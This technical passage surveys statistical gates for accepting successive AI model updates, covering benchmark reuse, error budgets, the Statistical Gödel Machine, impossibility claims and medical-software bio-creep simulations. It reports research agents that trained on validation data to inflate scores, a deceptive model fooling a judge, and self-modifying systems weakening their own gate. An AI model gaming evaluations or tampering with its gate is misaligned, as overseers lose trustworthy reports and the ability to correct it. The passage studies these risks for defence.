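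The proof uses the same tree of possible histories. A score between 0 and 1 can improve by a step of $\eta$ only about $1/\eta$ times, and between improvements the report stays the same. This limits the number of branches. After $t$ candidates, the chance that the reported score differs from the true score of the best candidate so far by more than $\varepsilon + \eta$ is at most

$$\exp\left(-2\varepsilon^2 n + \left(\tfrac{1}{\eta}+2\right)\log_2\tfrac{4t}{\eta} + 1\right)$$

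With a well-chosen step, the error shrinks roughly like $(\log k / n)^{1/3}$. For a hundred candidates and a total error of 2 points, the formula gives about 7 million prompts, which is more than using a fresh set for each candidate would take. The Ladder needs fewer prompts than fresh sets when the series is much longer. For ten thousand candidates, it would need about 10 million prompts, compared with 161 million for fresh sets.

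Blum and Hardt also offer a version that sets the step automatically, to one standard error of the paired difference between the new model and the previous best. The company's candidate would pass because its 1-point improvement exceeds the paired standard error of 0.7. This version has no proof, but it resisted the boosting attack in simulations with 4,000 test labels. When Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions to a competition on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine learning contests, this version produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's own leaderboard.

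Dwork and colleagues designed the reusable holdout for a developer who has two sets of data. In a safety setting, these could be an open set of prompts that the developer may study freely and a hidden set. For each candidate, an algorithm called Thresholdout compares the scores on the two sets. If they are close, it returns the open score, so the developer learns only that the hidden score is close to it. If they are far apart, it returns the hidden score with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. Noise in both the comparison and the returned hidden score limits how much any single hidden prompt can affect what the developer sees.

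The method can answer a number of questions that grows exponentially with the size of the hidden set, as long as the developer rarely overfits to the open set. The number of cases of overfitting it can handle grows almost as fast as the square of that size. But the constants are so large that, for 2-point accuracy with a hundred candidates, the theorem requires about 35 million prompts even if the guarantee lasts only until the first case of overfitting. Dwork and colleagues say that the settings in the proof are not intended for direct use. In their simulation they used looser settings with 10,000 holdout examples, and Thresholdout prevented the false 63% result. When they made 20 of the features informative, the analyst could still find a good classifier using Thresholdout.

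Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, study a problem closer to a gate, in which a developer proposes a series of changes to an algorithm and a statistical test approves each one only if it rejects the hypothesis that the change is unacceptable. The developer learns only whether each change was approved, so the possible changes again form a tree. Feng and colleagues divide the allowed chance of error among the branches and use the high correlation between successive versions, aiming to approve good changes with smaller test sets than the general bounds require. Separate theorems cover how to spread an error budget over a long series of accepted updates.

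This protection depends on counting everyone who receives feedback. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of test examples sufficient to guarantee the Ladder's accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. Five training teams with separate ladders on the same evaluation set could cause the same problem if they share their results.

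### Limits on any method

The Ladder doesn't score every candidate. A method that did so accurately, however the developer chose the candidates, would be more useful, but the number it could score is limited. Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, proved that no computationally efficient method can accurately answer about $n^3$ adaptively chosen questions from $n$ samples. Each question is about what share of a population has some property, such as being a prompt on which a given model fails. Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, lowered the limit to order $n^2$, which nearly matches what efficient methods can already do. If the developer fixes the questions in advance, the number that can be answered accurately can be almost exponential in $n$.

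Both proofs construct an analyst who uses the answers to work out which samples are in the hidden set. The technique comes from codes for tracing pirated copies of digital content. The analyst can then easily find a question whose answer on the samples differs from its answer on the population. For an evaluation set, that question could be the failure rate of a model that behaves well only on those prompts.

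The results assume that one-way functions exist, as most cryptographers believe. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The number of possible samples must also be far larger than $n$, as it is for prompts written in ordinary language. If each sample has enough yes-or-no features, on the order of $n^2$ in Steinke and Ullman's version, the results hold even against unlimited computing power and don't need the assumption about one-way functions.

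The analyst in these proofs also knows the whole population and chooses questions to cause an error. A company that writes its own prompts may come fairly close to knowing the population, but ordinary training doesn't resemble this deliberate search for errors. The theorems therefore rule out a general guarantee, but they don't predict how much harm a typical developer will suffer.

### How much harm reuse does in practice

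In image recognition, the measured harm from reusing test sets has been small. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image collections that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15% on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14% on ImageNet, but models kept nearly the same ranking (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026, *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*). Differences between the old and new images explained most of the fall. This is reassuring about reuse but less so about fresh test sets, since even a careful attempt to repeat the original collection process produced a noticeably harder test.

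Roelofs and colleagues, also in 2019, compared the public rankings in over a hundred Kaggle competitions, which participants could see while they worked, with final rankings on separate data. They found little sign of substantial overfitting. Blum and Hardt had already suggested that researchers may avoid overfitting by responding only when a result clearly beats the previous best, in effect running the Ladder by hand.

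*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) gives another explanation. Image classifiers tend to make the same mistakes, so testing a hundred of them gives far fewer than a hundred independent chances of a lucky score. The company's two models, which got the same result on 392 of 400 prompts, are an extreme case. A model can still improve on a similar one, since two models that agree on 85% of images can differ by up to 15 points in accuracy. Mania and colleagues left open whether other kinds of task show the same pattern.

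More recently, Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 models on five tasks, including three language tasks on which they fine-tuned small pretrained models. In each run, they drew 30 random training configurations and compared the one that scored best on a validation set with the one that scored best on the test set. On CIFAR-10, the two had the same test score in 48% of runs, nearly always because they were the same configuration. On a paraphrase-detection task, this happened in only 13% of runs. Choosing on the test set inflated scores, but the average inflation was smaller than the normal variation between runs in 20 of 24 combinations of model and task, and rankings barely changed.

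The paper calls this effect "adaptive overfitting", but the 30 configurations were random and did not depend on earlier scores. The experiment therefore measures the inflation from picking the best of 30, which the union bound already covers. It doesn't test what happens when each result influences the next attempt.

Bertran and colleagues tested this by having research agents built on Claude Opus write training code, see how the resulting model scored on a validation set, and try again, for up to several hundred rounds. The eight tasks included training a reward model on human preferences, but most had nothing to do with safety. Scores on the reused validation set stayed close to scores on data the agents never saw. The agents did at least as well when they learned only whether each model was the best so far. With this limited feedback, the gap on the five classification tasks was at most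 1.9 points, well inside the proven margins.

Their explanation is that successful training strategies are short, which leaves little room for quirks of the validation data. They compressed each strategy into a prompt of at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) and gave it to a new agent that had no access to the validation set. The new agent came within 5% of the original result, or beat it, for 38 of 41 checkpoints.

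The result changed when agents could read the validation examples and were told to maximise the score at all costs. Many trained on those examples, and at 38 of 102 checkpoints the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen data. New agents working from 128-token descriptions failed to reproduce any of these 38 inflated results. They also failed to reproduce 6 of the other 64, so the check gave some false alarms. A developer could check a suspicious safety gain the same way, by retraining from a short description without access to the evaluation set and seeing whether the gain returns.

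Most of this evidence comes from tests with thousands of examples and a single headline score. Safety evaluations often report results for many categories of harm, and each category gives developers another way to find an apparent improvement. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, prove that reporting many categories can undo the Ladder's protection. If users may weight the categories as they like, the number of test examples needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of categories. Once the number of categories reaches the order of $\log k$, the number of examples needed grows like $\sqrt{k}$ instead of $\log k$.

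Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks, using random rules that sent each question to one of two models. In one version of the attack, they learned a submission's overall score only when it set a new record. In the other, they learned a submission's category scores unless an earlier submission had matched or beaten it in every category. In both versions, they then combined the promising rules by majority vote, much as in the boosting attack. Averaged over the benchmarks, the final system ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 49% of trials with overall scores and 95% with category scores. The attacks took between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, far more than most developers would make, and they leave open how often the same problem arises in ordinary development.

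## Proven bounds on accepting a long series of updates

Even with fresh prompts in every round, a gate will sometimes accept a candidate it should have rejected, and these mistakes add up over a long series. Several methods can limit the chance that a series contains any such mistake by requiring more evidence for each update. One researcher claims that most gates will eventually be unable to meet that requirement.

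### How small errors add up

Suppose 10% of a company's candidates are unsafe and its gate passes 5% of those. Each round has a 0.5% chance of a false acceptance. If the rounds are independent, the chance of no false acceptances in 100 rounds is $0.995^{100}$, or about 61%. For 1,000 rounds, it is less than 1%. To raise the 100-round chance to 95%, the company would need a gate that passes only about 0.5% of unsafe candidates.

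The same gate does much better when measured by the share of its acceptances that are false. If it passes 80% of safe candidates, 100 rounds will produce an average of 72 correct acceptances and 0.5 false ones, so this share is less than 1%. The share stays the same however many rounds there are, while the chance of at least one false acceptance (the family-wise error rate) rises towards 100%.

It is reasonable to control the share of acceptances that are false if each bad update does limited harm that later rounds can undo. TRUST, an acceptance method covered in a later section, controls this share. If one unsafe model could do lasting damage or pass its faults on to every later model, the chance of any false acceptance matters more.

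### Dividing an error budget among the rounds

To limit that chance, a company can fix an error budget, say 5%, and give each round a part of it. By the union bound, the chance of any false acceptance is then at most 5%, whether or not the rounds are independent. If the company knows that there will be 100 rounds, it can allow each one 0.05%. If it doesn't know how many there will be, it can allow round $k$

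$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}$$

where $\delta$ is the whole budget. Since $\frac{1}{k(k+1)} = \frac{1}{k} - \frac{1}{k+1}$, the terms cancel when added up, and the total never exceeds $\delta$.

A smaller allowance means that a candidate needs stronger evidence to pass. Take the company's earlier example, in which the candidate is truly 1 point better than the incumbent and the two get different results on 2% of prompts. For an 80% chance that the gate accepts this candidate, the company would need roughly the following:

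| Round | Allowed chance of false acceptance | Fresh prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 1,500 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 3,300 |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 5,300 |

With equal allowances over 100 rounds, each round would take about 3,300 fresh prompts, or 330,000 in all. The number per round grows slowly, but a company with only 400 prompts would soon be able to accept only very large improvements. Rejected candidates also use up the budget, because the gate could have accepted them by mistake.

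### The Statistical Gödel Machine

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) builds a full acceptance procedure around such a budget. It is named after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 proposal for a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove the rewrite is useful. Such proofs are very hard to find for systems that learn from data, so the statistical version accepts a test result in place of a proof.

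In each round, the developer may use any earlier results to develop a candidate. The developer then freezes the candidate, the incumbent, the scoring rule and the test, and sets aside that round's share of the budget. The developer collects new evidence only after this step, by running both models on freshly drawn prompts. If the candidate passes the test, it replaces the incumbent. Otherwise the incumbent stays, and the budget share is used up. An interrupted test also uses up its share, so the developer can't keep restarting a test until the candidate passes.

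One of the tests uses only the prompts on which the two models get different results. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, it has at most a 50% chance of winning each of these disagreements. The company's candidate won 6 of 8. A candidate with exactly a 50% chance on each would do at least that well 14% of the time, far above the 2.5% allowed in round 1, so this gate would reject the company's candidate. In round 100, the candidate would need to win 18 disagreements out of 18.

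Another test lets the developer look at the results as they come in and stop early. It works like a series of bets on the candidate, starting with one unit of imaginary money. For a fixed fraction $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the money after $n$ prompts is

$$E_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 + \lambda X_i)$$

where $X_i$ is 1 if only the candidate passes prompt $i$, −1 if only the incumbent does, and 0 if they get the same result. If the candidate is no better, the money doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. The gate therefore accepts if the money reaches $1/\alpha_k$, which is 40 units in round 1 and 2,200 in round 10.

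Wu and colleagues prove that the chance of ever accepting a candidate that is no better than the incumbent is at most $\delta$. This holds even though earlier results shape later candidates, because each test is valid given everything that happened before it. It follows that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the incumbent never gets worse. But this requires that:

- the developer measures every candidate against the same objective, on the same population of prompts;
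- the evidence in each round is new;
- the model that the developer installs is exactly the one that passed, and nothing else about the system changes;
- candidates can't alter the gate, its data or its record of the budget.

The guarantee also covers safety only if safety is the objective. If the objective is task performance, safety can fall in every round. The guarantee does not make an unsafe starting model safe or limit how bad a false acceptance can be. It also applies only if the gate requires each candidate to be better than the incumbent. A gate that accepts any candidate that is not much worse can let small declines accumulate, a problem known as bio-creep in the approval of medical software.

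Wu and colleagues show that a developer can meet the requirement for new evidence by drawing prompts at random from the same fixed pool in every round, even when earlier rounds have revealed the results on some of them. However, the guarantee then covers only performance on that pool, not on the population it came from. A model that had memorised the pool would pass without violating the guarantee, because it would be better on the pool.

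The experiments measure task performance or made-up quantities, not safety. One simulated 2,000 series of 40 rounds each, with settings for a numerical integration routine as the candidates. A gate that relied on eight quick comparisons accepted at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of the series. The Statistical Gödel Machine never accepted one and reached a slightly higher final success rate, but it used about nine times as many comparisons. Testing every candidate at the ordinary 5% level, with no shared error budget, also produced no mistakes and used fewer comparisons than the Statistical Gödel Machine.

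In a second set of simulations, the shared budget cut the proportion of series with a false acceptance from 3–4% to at most 0.2%. Nearly all the mistakes it prevented were acceptances of changes with no effect. It also blocked useful changes. When the largest available improvements were small, the gate with the shared budget accepted about 0.3 improvements per series, compared with 1.3 for the ordinary 5% test. This was partly because the betting fraction suited small improvements poorly, but with at most 512 observations, no valid test could have had more than a 15% chance of accepting such an improvement in round 10.

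One demonstration used real checkpoints of an image classifier. The gate accepted a checkpoint that was about 12 points more accurate than its parent. It then rejected a second checkpoint, trained from the first, that scored 0.4 points higher on development data but won only 401 of 806 disagreements with the first on the confirmation data. This shows that the procedure can run, but two rounds are far too few to check its error rate.

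### Repeating an unreliable verdict

A developer can meet a strict error limit by collecting more prompts. If the gate relies on a judge whose verdicts vary between runs, the developer can also run the gate several times on the same candidate and take a majority vote.

Without such repetition, errors add up quickly. If each of three independent selections has a 1/4 chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake is $1 - (3/4)^3 = 37/64$, or 58%. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, proves that if each run errs at most a third of the time, the majority verdict of $N$ independent runs, with $N$ odd, is wrong with probability at most $e^{-N/18}$. By the union bound, a developer who makes $M$ selections can keep the chance of any error below $\delta$ by using an odd number of runs for each, with

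$$N \ge 18 \ln(M/\delta)$$

For 100 selections and a 5% budget, this gives 137 runs per selection. For 10,000 selections, it gives only 221. The formula is somewhat conservative, and an exact calculation for 100 selections gives fewer than 100 runs per selection.

The error limit of a third has to hold for every candidate, including the ones hardest to judge. Suppose the judge is right 90% of the time on average but wrong 60% of the time about one deceptive model. A majority vote over 137 runs would then accept that model with probability 99%, compared with 60% for a single run. The runs must also be independent, and Lu notes that correlated judges do not meet this condition.

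Lu treats the choice of a successor as a separate problem from the reliability of the judge. A sufficient method uses fresh paired evaluations, an error budget that accounts for earlier results, and an allowance for the difference between evaluation and deployment. For example, if the comparison could favour the candidate by 2 points more in evaluation than in deployment, the candidate would need to win by 2 points plus the margin for sampling error. The developer has to justify that allowance with outside evidence, because it can't be determined from the evaluation results.

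### The Two-Gate rule

The methods so far assign a risk to each decision. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) instead prove one bound that covers every model the developer could reach, in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*. They study systems that can change their own design as well as their weights. An example is a program that fits curves to data and switches to a more complicated type of curve whenever that fits better. Each change looks like an improvement, but without a limit on complexity the program will eventually be able to fit any set of examples, including pure noise.

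The Two-Gate rule prevents this by adding a limit on capacity, the variety of behaviours that a family of models can produce. The usual measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples to which the family can assign yes-or-no labels in every possible combination. Before seeing the validation data, the developer fixes a family with capacity at most $K$. The rule accepts an update only if the new model belongs to that family and its validation error satisfies

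$$\hat{R}_{\text{new}} \le \hat{R}_{\text{old}} - (2\varepsilon + \tau)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ bounds the difference between validation error and true error for every model in the family. It appears twice because the old model's validation error could be too high and the new model's too low. With high probability, every accepted update then lowers the true error by at least $\tau$.

The developer can use the same validation set for the whole series because the bound already covers every model in the family. The guarantee doesn't weaken with the number of updates, but the rule limits how many the gate can accept. If the error starts at 5% and every update must reduce it by at least half a percentage point, the gate can accept at most ten updates.

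The rule's weakness is the size of $\varepsilon$, which is roughly $\sqrt{(K + \ln(1/\delta))/n}$ for capacity $K$ and $n$ validation examples, ignoring a constant factor. With $K = 1{,}000$, an $\varepsilon$ of 2 points requires about 2.5 million examples. A large neural network has a far higher capacity, generally at least on the order of its number of weights. Checkpoints from one language model would all belong to the same family, so the capacity limit would not exclude any of them, but the required margin would be more than 100 points, so none could pass. The rule is more practical for choosing a few settings of a model that otherwise stays fixed.

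Like the Statistical Gödel Machine, the rule assumes that the system can't change its own gate. Wang and colleagues point out that a system choosing its own modifications may come under pressure to weaken the gate. Something else therefore has to protect the gate, a problem they don't claim to have solved.

### Scrivens's impossibility claim

All these methods make it harder for useful updates to pass. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) argues that gates that classify candidates as safe or unsafe can't avoid this, and that over a long enough series they must either take on unlimited risk or stop accepting updates. The paper and the companion paper that tests it are both single-author preprints.

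Let $a_n$ be the chance that a safe candidate passes in round $n$, and $b_n$ the chance that an unsafe one does. Scrivens asks for a gate that meets two conditions over an endless series:

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} b_n < \infty \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} a_n = \infty$$

The condition on $b_n$ keeps the total risk finite. The condition on $a_n$ means that the gate never stops accepting safe candidates.

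The gate sees only measurements of a candidate, such as a safety score, and accepts if they fall in some region $A$. Let $P_u$ be the distribution of these measurements for unsafe candidates, and let $\ell(x)$ be the likelihood ratio of safe to unsafe for a measurement $x$. Hölder's inequality, a standard result about integrals, then gives for any $q > 1$

$$a_n = \int_A \ell \, dP_u \le \left(\int \ell^{\,q} \, dP_u\right)^{1/q} b_n^{\,1-1/q} = C\, b_n^{\,\beta}$$

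with $\beta = 1 - 1/q$. The constant $C$ is finite if the measurements of safe and unsafe candidates overlap enough. In that case, a gate that lets through very few unsafe candidates can't let through many safe ones either.

If $b_n$ falls like $1/n^2$, as it does under the schedule $\delta/[k(k+1)]$, then $a_n$ falls at least as fast as $1/n^{2\beta}$. Choosing $q$ above 2 makes the exponent $2\beta$ greater than 1, so the sum of the $a_n$ is finite and the gate will almost surely stop accepting safe candidates at some point. The same argument works whenever $b_n$ falls like $1/n^p$ with $p$ above 1.

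It doesn't work for every schedule. If $b_n$ falls like $1/(n \ln^2 n)$, the total risk is still finite, but the sum of $b_n^{\beta}$ is not, so the inequality no longer forces the gate to stop. Scrivens acknowledges that the best possible gate could meet both conditions in this case, but offers a ceiling that covers all schedules for a finite number of rounds. If the measurements are normally distributed with the same spread, and the averages for safe and unsafe candidates are $\Delta$ standard deviations apart, the expected number of acceptances in $N$ rounds is at most

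$$N \cdot \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(B/N) + \Delta\right)$$

where $B$ is the sum of the $b_n$ and every candidate is safe. With $\Delta = 1$, $N = 100$ and $B = 0.1$, the gate may pass 0.1% of unsafe candidates in each round. Its threshold must then be 3.09 standard deviations above the unsafe average, which is 2.09 above the safe average. Only 1.8% of safe candidates score that high, so the gate would accept about 1.8 out of 100. For a million rounds with $B = 1$, the ceiling is about 87.

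These figures make the trade-off look slightly worse than it is, because $B$ is the expected number of false acceptances if every candidate is unsafe. If only 10% are unsafe, $B = 0.1$ corresponds to about a 1% chance of any false acceptance in the series. Allowing a 5% chance raises $B$ to 0.5, but the gate could still accept only about 5 of the 90 safe candidates.

### More evidence for each candidate

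The claim depends on $\Delta$ staying fixed. Scrivens has a version of the theorem in which the distributions can change from round to round, but the difference between them must stay below a fixed limit. In a safety evaluation, that difference depends partly on how much testing the developer does. If one test separates safe and unsafe candidates by 1 standard deviation, the average of $m$ tests with independent errors separates them by $\sqrt{m}$. Putting this into the ceiling for 100 safe candidates and $B = 0.1$ changes the result completely:

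| Independent tests per candidate | Separation $\Delta$ | Expected acceptances, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 2 | 14 |
| 9 | 3 | 46 |
| 16 | 4 | 82 |
| 25 | 5 | 97 |

The amount of testing can grow slowly even in an endless series. Suppose the company follows the schedule $\delta/[k(k+1)]$ with a 5% budget and wants to accept at least half of all safe candidates in every round. It would need 4 tests per candidate in round 1, 20 in round 100 and 56 in round one million. With that much testing, an ordinary threshold on an average score would satisfy both of Scrivens's conditions.

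Wu and colleagues prove a similar limit under a more narrowly stated assumption. The expected number of acceptances is finite if there is a fixed cap on how strongly the evidence from one round can favour a candidate and the allowances for each round add up to a finite total. They note that this doesn't mean every safe system must stop improving, and that the result may no longer apply if a developer collects more evidence per candidate. The limit can also be far too high to matter. With 512 yes-or-no observations per candidate, it is $2^{512}\delta$ acceptances.

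More tests help only if they add new information about safety. If a tenth of the variance in each test's error is common to all the tests, averaging can't raise $\Delta$ above about 3.2, and the ceiling in the table can't rise above 53 however many tests the company runs. If unsafe candidates behave exactly like safe ones in every test, $\Delta$ is zero and the ceiling is 0.1. Scrivens's argument is therefore sound for evaluations with limited validity, but it doesn't establish a limit on testing in general.

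The companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026), doesn't settle the question. All eighteen classifier gates that Scrivens tested on a simulated robot controller with 240 weights failed to meet the two conditions. But most of them let through unsafe candidates at a roughly constant rate, and any gate that does so accumulates unlimited risk over an endless series, however accurate it is. One gate avoided this only by rejecting almost every candidate. Most of the classifiers also judged controllers from their weights, or from simple statistics of the weights, without running the controllers, whereas a safety evaluation observes what a model does.

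Scrivens also tested three gates that did run the controller. With short trial runs, they made 17, 34 and 54 false acceptances over 200 rounds. When the gates had access to the full safety check, two of these totals fell to zero and the gates still accepted many safe candidates, but the third total rose from 34 to 52. So in two of the three cases, more evidence per candidate reduced false acceptances, as the table above would predict. Scrivens objects that running the full check every time requires too many resources.

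### Accepting only small changes to the weights

Scrivens proposes proving that candidates are safe instead of classifying them. The proof starts from a model that has passed a safety check by a margin $m$. It assumes that moving the weights by a distance $d$ can worsen the safety measure by at most $L \times d$, where $L$ is called a Lipschitz constant. Any model whose weights are within a distance $m/L$ of the original is then safe on everything the check covered. The gate accepts candidates within this distance and rejects all others, so it makes no false acceptances if $L$ is correct.

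This is also a yes-or-no rule based on a measurement of the candidate, in this case distance. It can avoid the impossibility result because that result assumes overlap, and there is none inside the ball, which contains no unsafe candidates. This is further evidence that the overlap depends on what the gate measures.

Finding $L$ is difficult for a large model. Scrivens applied the method to GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with 147,456 trainable weights added to it. A model counted as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value. The gate accepted 35.2% of safe candidates. All 50 models sampled from inside the ball were safe, which shows with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 6%. At this scale, the proof of the stronger claim, that there are no false acceptances, depends on an estimate of $L$ from 100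 random directions, multiplied by five for caution. Random directions could easily miss the steepest one among 147,456 dimensions.

For much smaller networks, with up to 17,408 weights, Scrivens calculated valid values of $L$ and found no unsafe models inside the ball, but the accepted changes were tiny. On the 240-weight controller, the gate accepted all 500 candidates with no false acceptances, so a gate that accepted everything would have done equally well. These changes were about thirty times smaller than those on which the classifiers failed. The ball gate would have accepted fewer than one in a million changes as large as those given to the classifiers.

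A developer can accept updates beyond the first ball by repeating the full safety check whenever the model reaches the edge, then drawing a new ball around the new position. In one robot-arm experiment that relied on estimated values of $L$, four of five runs had no false acceptances and the fifth had six in 400 checks. Scrivens also used this method while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7.6 billion weights, for 200 steps. The model passed all 42 full checks when each used ten prompts. In a second run with 50 prompts per check, the model failed 20 of 49 checks, and the final model did not pass. The ball gate accepted more than three-quarters of the steps in both runs because it measures only how far the weights have moved since the last full check.

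## Simulations of selection over many generations

A simulation estimates how an acceptance rule usually performs in one invented setting, whereas a proof limits the worst it can do. Because the researcher sets each model's true quality, they can easily count errors that would stay hidden in practice. One study simulates acceptance rules that tolerate small losses, and another simulates selection on a test that only partly measures what matters.

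### How small tolerated losses add up

Suppose the company's gate now accepts any candidate whose failure rate is at most 1 percentage point above the incumbent's. The company might want this rule because a new version is cheaper to run or better at something else. The incumbent fails on 5% of requests. If each of ten successive updates adds 1 point to the failure rate, the gate accepts all ten and the rate reaches 15%, even though every test result is correct.

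The damage depends on which model the gate uses as its reference. This table gives the highest failure rate the company could reach after ten updates, assuming that the test is perfectly accurate:

| The gate compares each candidate with | Ten declines in a row | Five updates lower the rate to 3%, then five raise it |
|---|---|---|
| The incumbent | 15% | 8% |
| The original model | 6% | 6% |
| Every version adopted so far | 6% | 4% |

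Comparing each new version with the original model stops the unlimited decline, but the company can still lose everything it has gained since. Comparing each new version with every earlier one prevents both problems.

Using more prompts makes this problem worse. Suppose the gate requires 95% confidence that the loss is below 1 point, the candidate is actually half a point worse, and the two models get different results on 2% of prompts. The candidate then has a 17% chance of passing with 400 prompts, 80% with 5,000 and more than 99.9% with 20,000. With 20,000 prompts, ten such updates would almost certainly all pass, raising the failure rate from 5% to 10%.

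Drug regulators encountered this problem first. A company can win approval for a new drug through a non-inferiority trial, by showing that the drug is not worse than an existing one by more than a fixed margin. If each new drug then becomes the standard for the next trial, effectiveness can decline slightly each time, which statisticians call bio-creep.

### Six approval policies for medical software

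*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated bio-creep in software that diagnoses patients. Until then, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved only "locked" algorithms, which stay the same after approval. In 2019 it proposed letting manufacturers update their software under a protocol agreed in advance, but did not specify what the protocol should require.

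The simulated software gives a yes-or-no diagnosis. It has two measures of quality: sensitivity, the share of sick patients it identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. An update from model $f$ to model $f'$ is acceptable if

$$m_k(f') \ge m_k(f) - \varepsilon \ \text{ for both measures, and } \ m_k(f') > m_k(f) \ \text{ for at least one}$$

where $m_k$ is the true value of measure $k$ and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated loss, 5 points in all the simulations. So every acceptable update improves something.

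Even so, two individually acceptable updates can together lower both sensitivity and specificity. Suppose one update lowers sensitivity by 2.5 points and raises specificity by 1.25, and the next raises sensitivity by 1.25 points and lowers specificity by 2.5. Both measures end up 1.25 points lower. A gate that compared the last model with the first would reject it. A chat assistant could decline in the same way if its developer accepted a series of small trade-offs between harmful answers and needless refusals.

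Four of the policies that Feng and colleagues compared are simple:

- Blind approves every update.
- Fixed never approves an update, so the first model stays in use.
- Reset tests each candidate against the incumbent, with a 5% risk of error.
- Baseline tests each candidate against the first model, with the same risk.

The other two are aACP-BAC and aACP-BABR, where aACP stands for "automatic algorithmic change protocol". Both count an approval as bad if the new model is unacceptable compared with any model approved earlier, so bio-creep counts as an error even when each step was acceptable.

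aACP-BAC limits the bad approval count, which is the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window of time. In the simulations, the window was 15 rounds and the limit was 0.2. A candidate has to prove itself acceptable compared with every approved model, starting with the oldest, and testing stops at the first failure. Each candidate gets a small allowance for error, and it can use the whole allowance in every one of these comparisons. This is safe because a bad candidate can't win approval unless it passes the first comparison that it ought to fail.

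The allowances within any window must add up to no more than 0.2. If a new candidate arrives every round and all get the same allowance, each gets a little over 1%, compared with 5% under Reset. Unlike an error budget that has to last forever, the allowance returns once the tests that used it leave the window, so the gate never becomes impossibly strict. The drawback is a weaker guarantee, which would permit about 2.5 bad approvals over 200 rounds.

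aACP-BABR controls a ratio instead of a count, for manufacturers who can tolerate an occasional bad update if the software is improving overall. It uses the same tests for approval and adds a stricter test of whether an approved model is better than the previous "benchmark" on both measures. If so, that model becomes the new benchmark and the policy gains extra allowance. It then keeps the expected number of bad approvals, divided by one plus the expected number of new benchmarks, below 0.2. It applies a matching limit to false benchmarks.

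Feng and colleagues deliberately did not measure bad approvals as a share of all approvals, because a manufacturer could make its bad approvals look rare by adding harmless ones. If one model has better sensitivity and another has better specificity, each can be acceptable compared with the other, so the manufacturer could collect harmless approvals by switching back and forth between them.

Like the Statistical Gödel Machine, both policies need new data for every test. In the peer-reviewed version of the study, *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device* (2021), Feng and colleagues specify patient data collected after the manufacturer has proposed the candidate.

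### Where bio-creep occurred

Feng and colleagues ran each simulation 50 times. In one, the manufacturer proposed slowly worsening models for 200 rounds, using the alternating pattern above. In another, which lasted 100 rounds, the proposals improved for 15 rounds, then switched between worsening and improving every ten rounds. Two further simulations tested how well the policies let good updates through. In one, the manufacturer retrained the same kind of model on a growing set of data for 40 rounds. In the other, it proposed large improvements of 4 points on both measures for 20 rounds.

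The table gives the average of sensitivity and specificity for the model in use at the end, as a percentage:

| Policy | Slow decline | Rises and falls | Growing data | Large improvements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 79 | 70 | 63 | 68 |
| Blind | 50 | 71 | 96 | 80 |
| Reset | 72 | 80 | 96 | 80 |
| Baseline | 78 | 75 | 96 | 80 |
| aACP-BAC | 78 | 80 | 95 | 80 |
| aACP-BABR | 78 | 80 | 95 | 80 |

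A score of 50 is no better than guessing. Blind ended there in the slow decline because it accepted every step down.

In the slow decline, Reset consistently let bio-creep occur. It approved about nine updates on average, and the final model was about 7 points worse than the first on both measures. Baseline approved only one or two updates and lost about 1 point. When the proposals rose and fell, Baseline did badly and Reset did well. Early improvements had made the software much better than the first model, so Baseline could accept almost any later update. It approved about 42 updates, including an expected 6.3 bad ones in its worst window. A manufacturer that tested the policies in only one of these situations could easily choose the wrong one.

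aACP-BAC and aACP-BABR did well in both. Neither made a bad approval in any of the 50 runs of either simulation, though with so few runs the true chance of one could be as high as about 6% per run. They still lost about 1 point in the slow decline, because the first alternating update really was acceptable under the definition and they usually approved it. A 5-point margin permits some loss even when a policy applies it correctly.

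### The cost in good updates

Judging by final scores, the stricter policies seem to sacrifice almost no quality, because as data grows, a policy that rejects several small improvements can catch up later by approving one large one. But patients depend on the software throughout, so Feng and colleagues also measured average quality over the whole period.

In the simulation with growing data, the combined average of sensitivity and specificity over all 40 rounds was 92% under Blind, 86% under Reset and 84% under both controlled policies, aACP-BAC and aACP-BABR. Blind approved 38 updates, Reset three or four, and aACP-BAC about two. In the simulation with large improvements, the averages were 79% for Blind, 77% for Reset, 76% for aACP-BABR and 75% for aACP-BAC. The extra allowance available to aACP-BABR therefore made little difference, even in the simulation where it had the best chance to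 gain it.

The paper's results for this last simulation are inconsistent. The text reports an average difference of 4% between the final models under aACP-BABR and Reset, but the results table lists the same final quality for both, about 80%.

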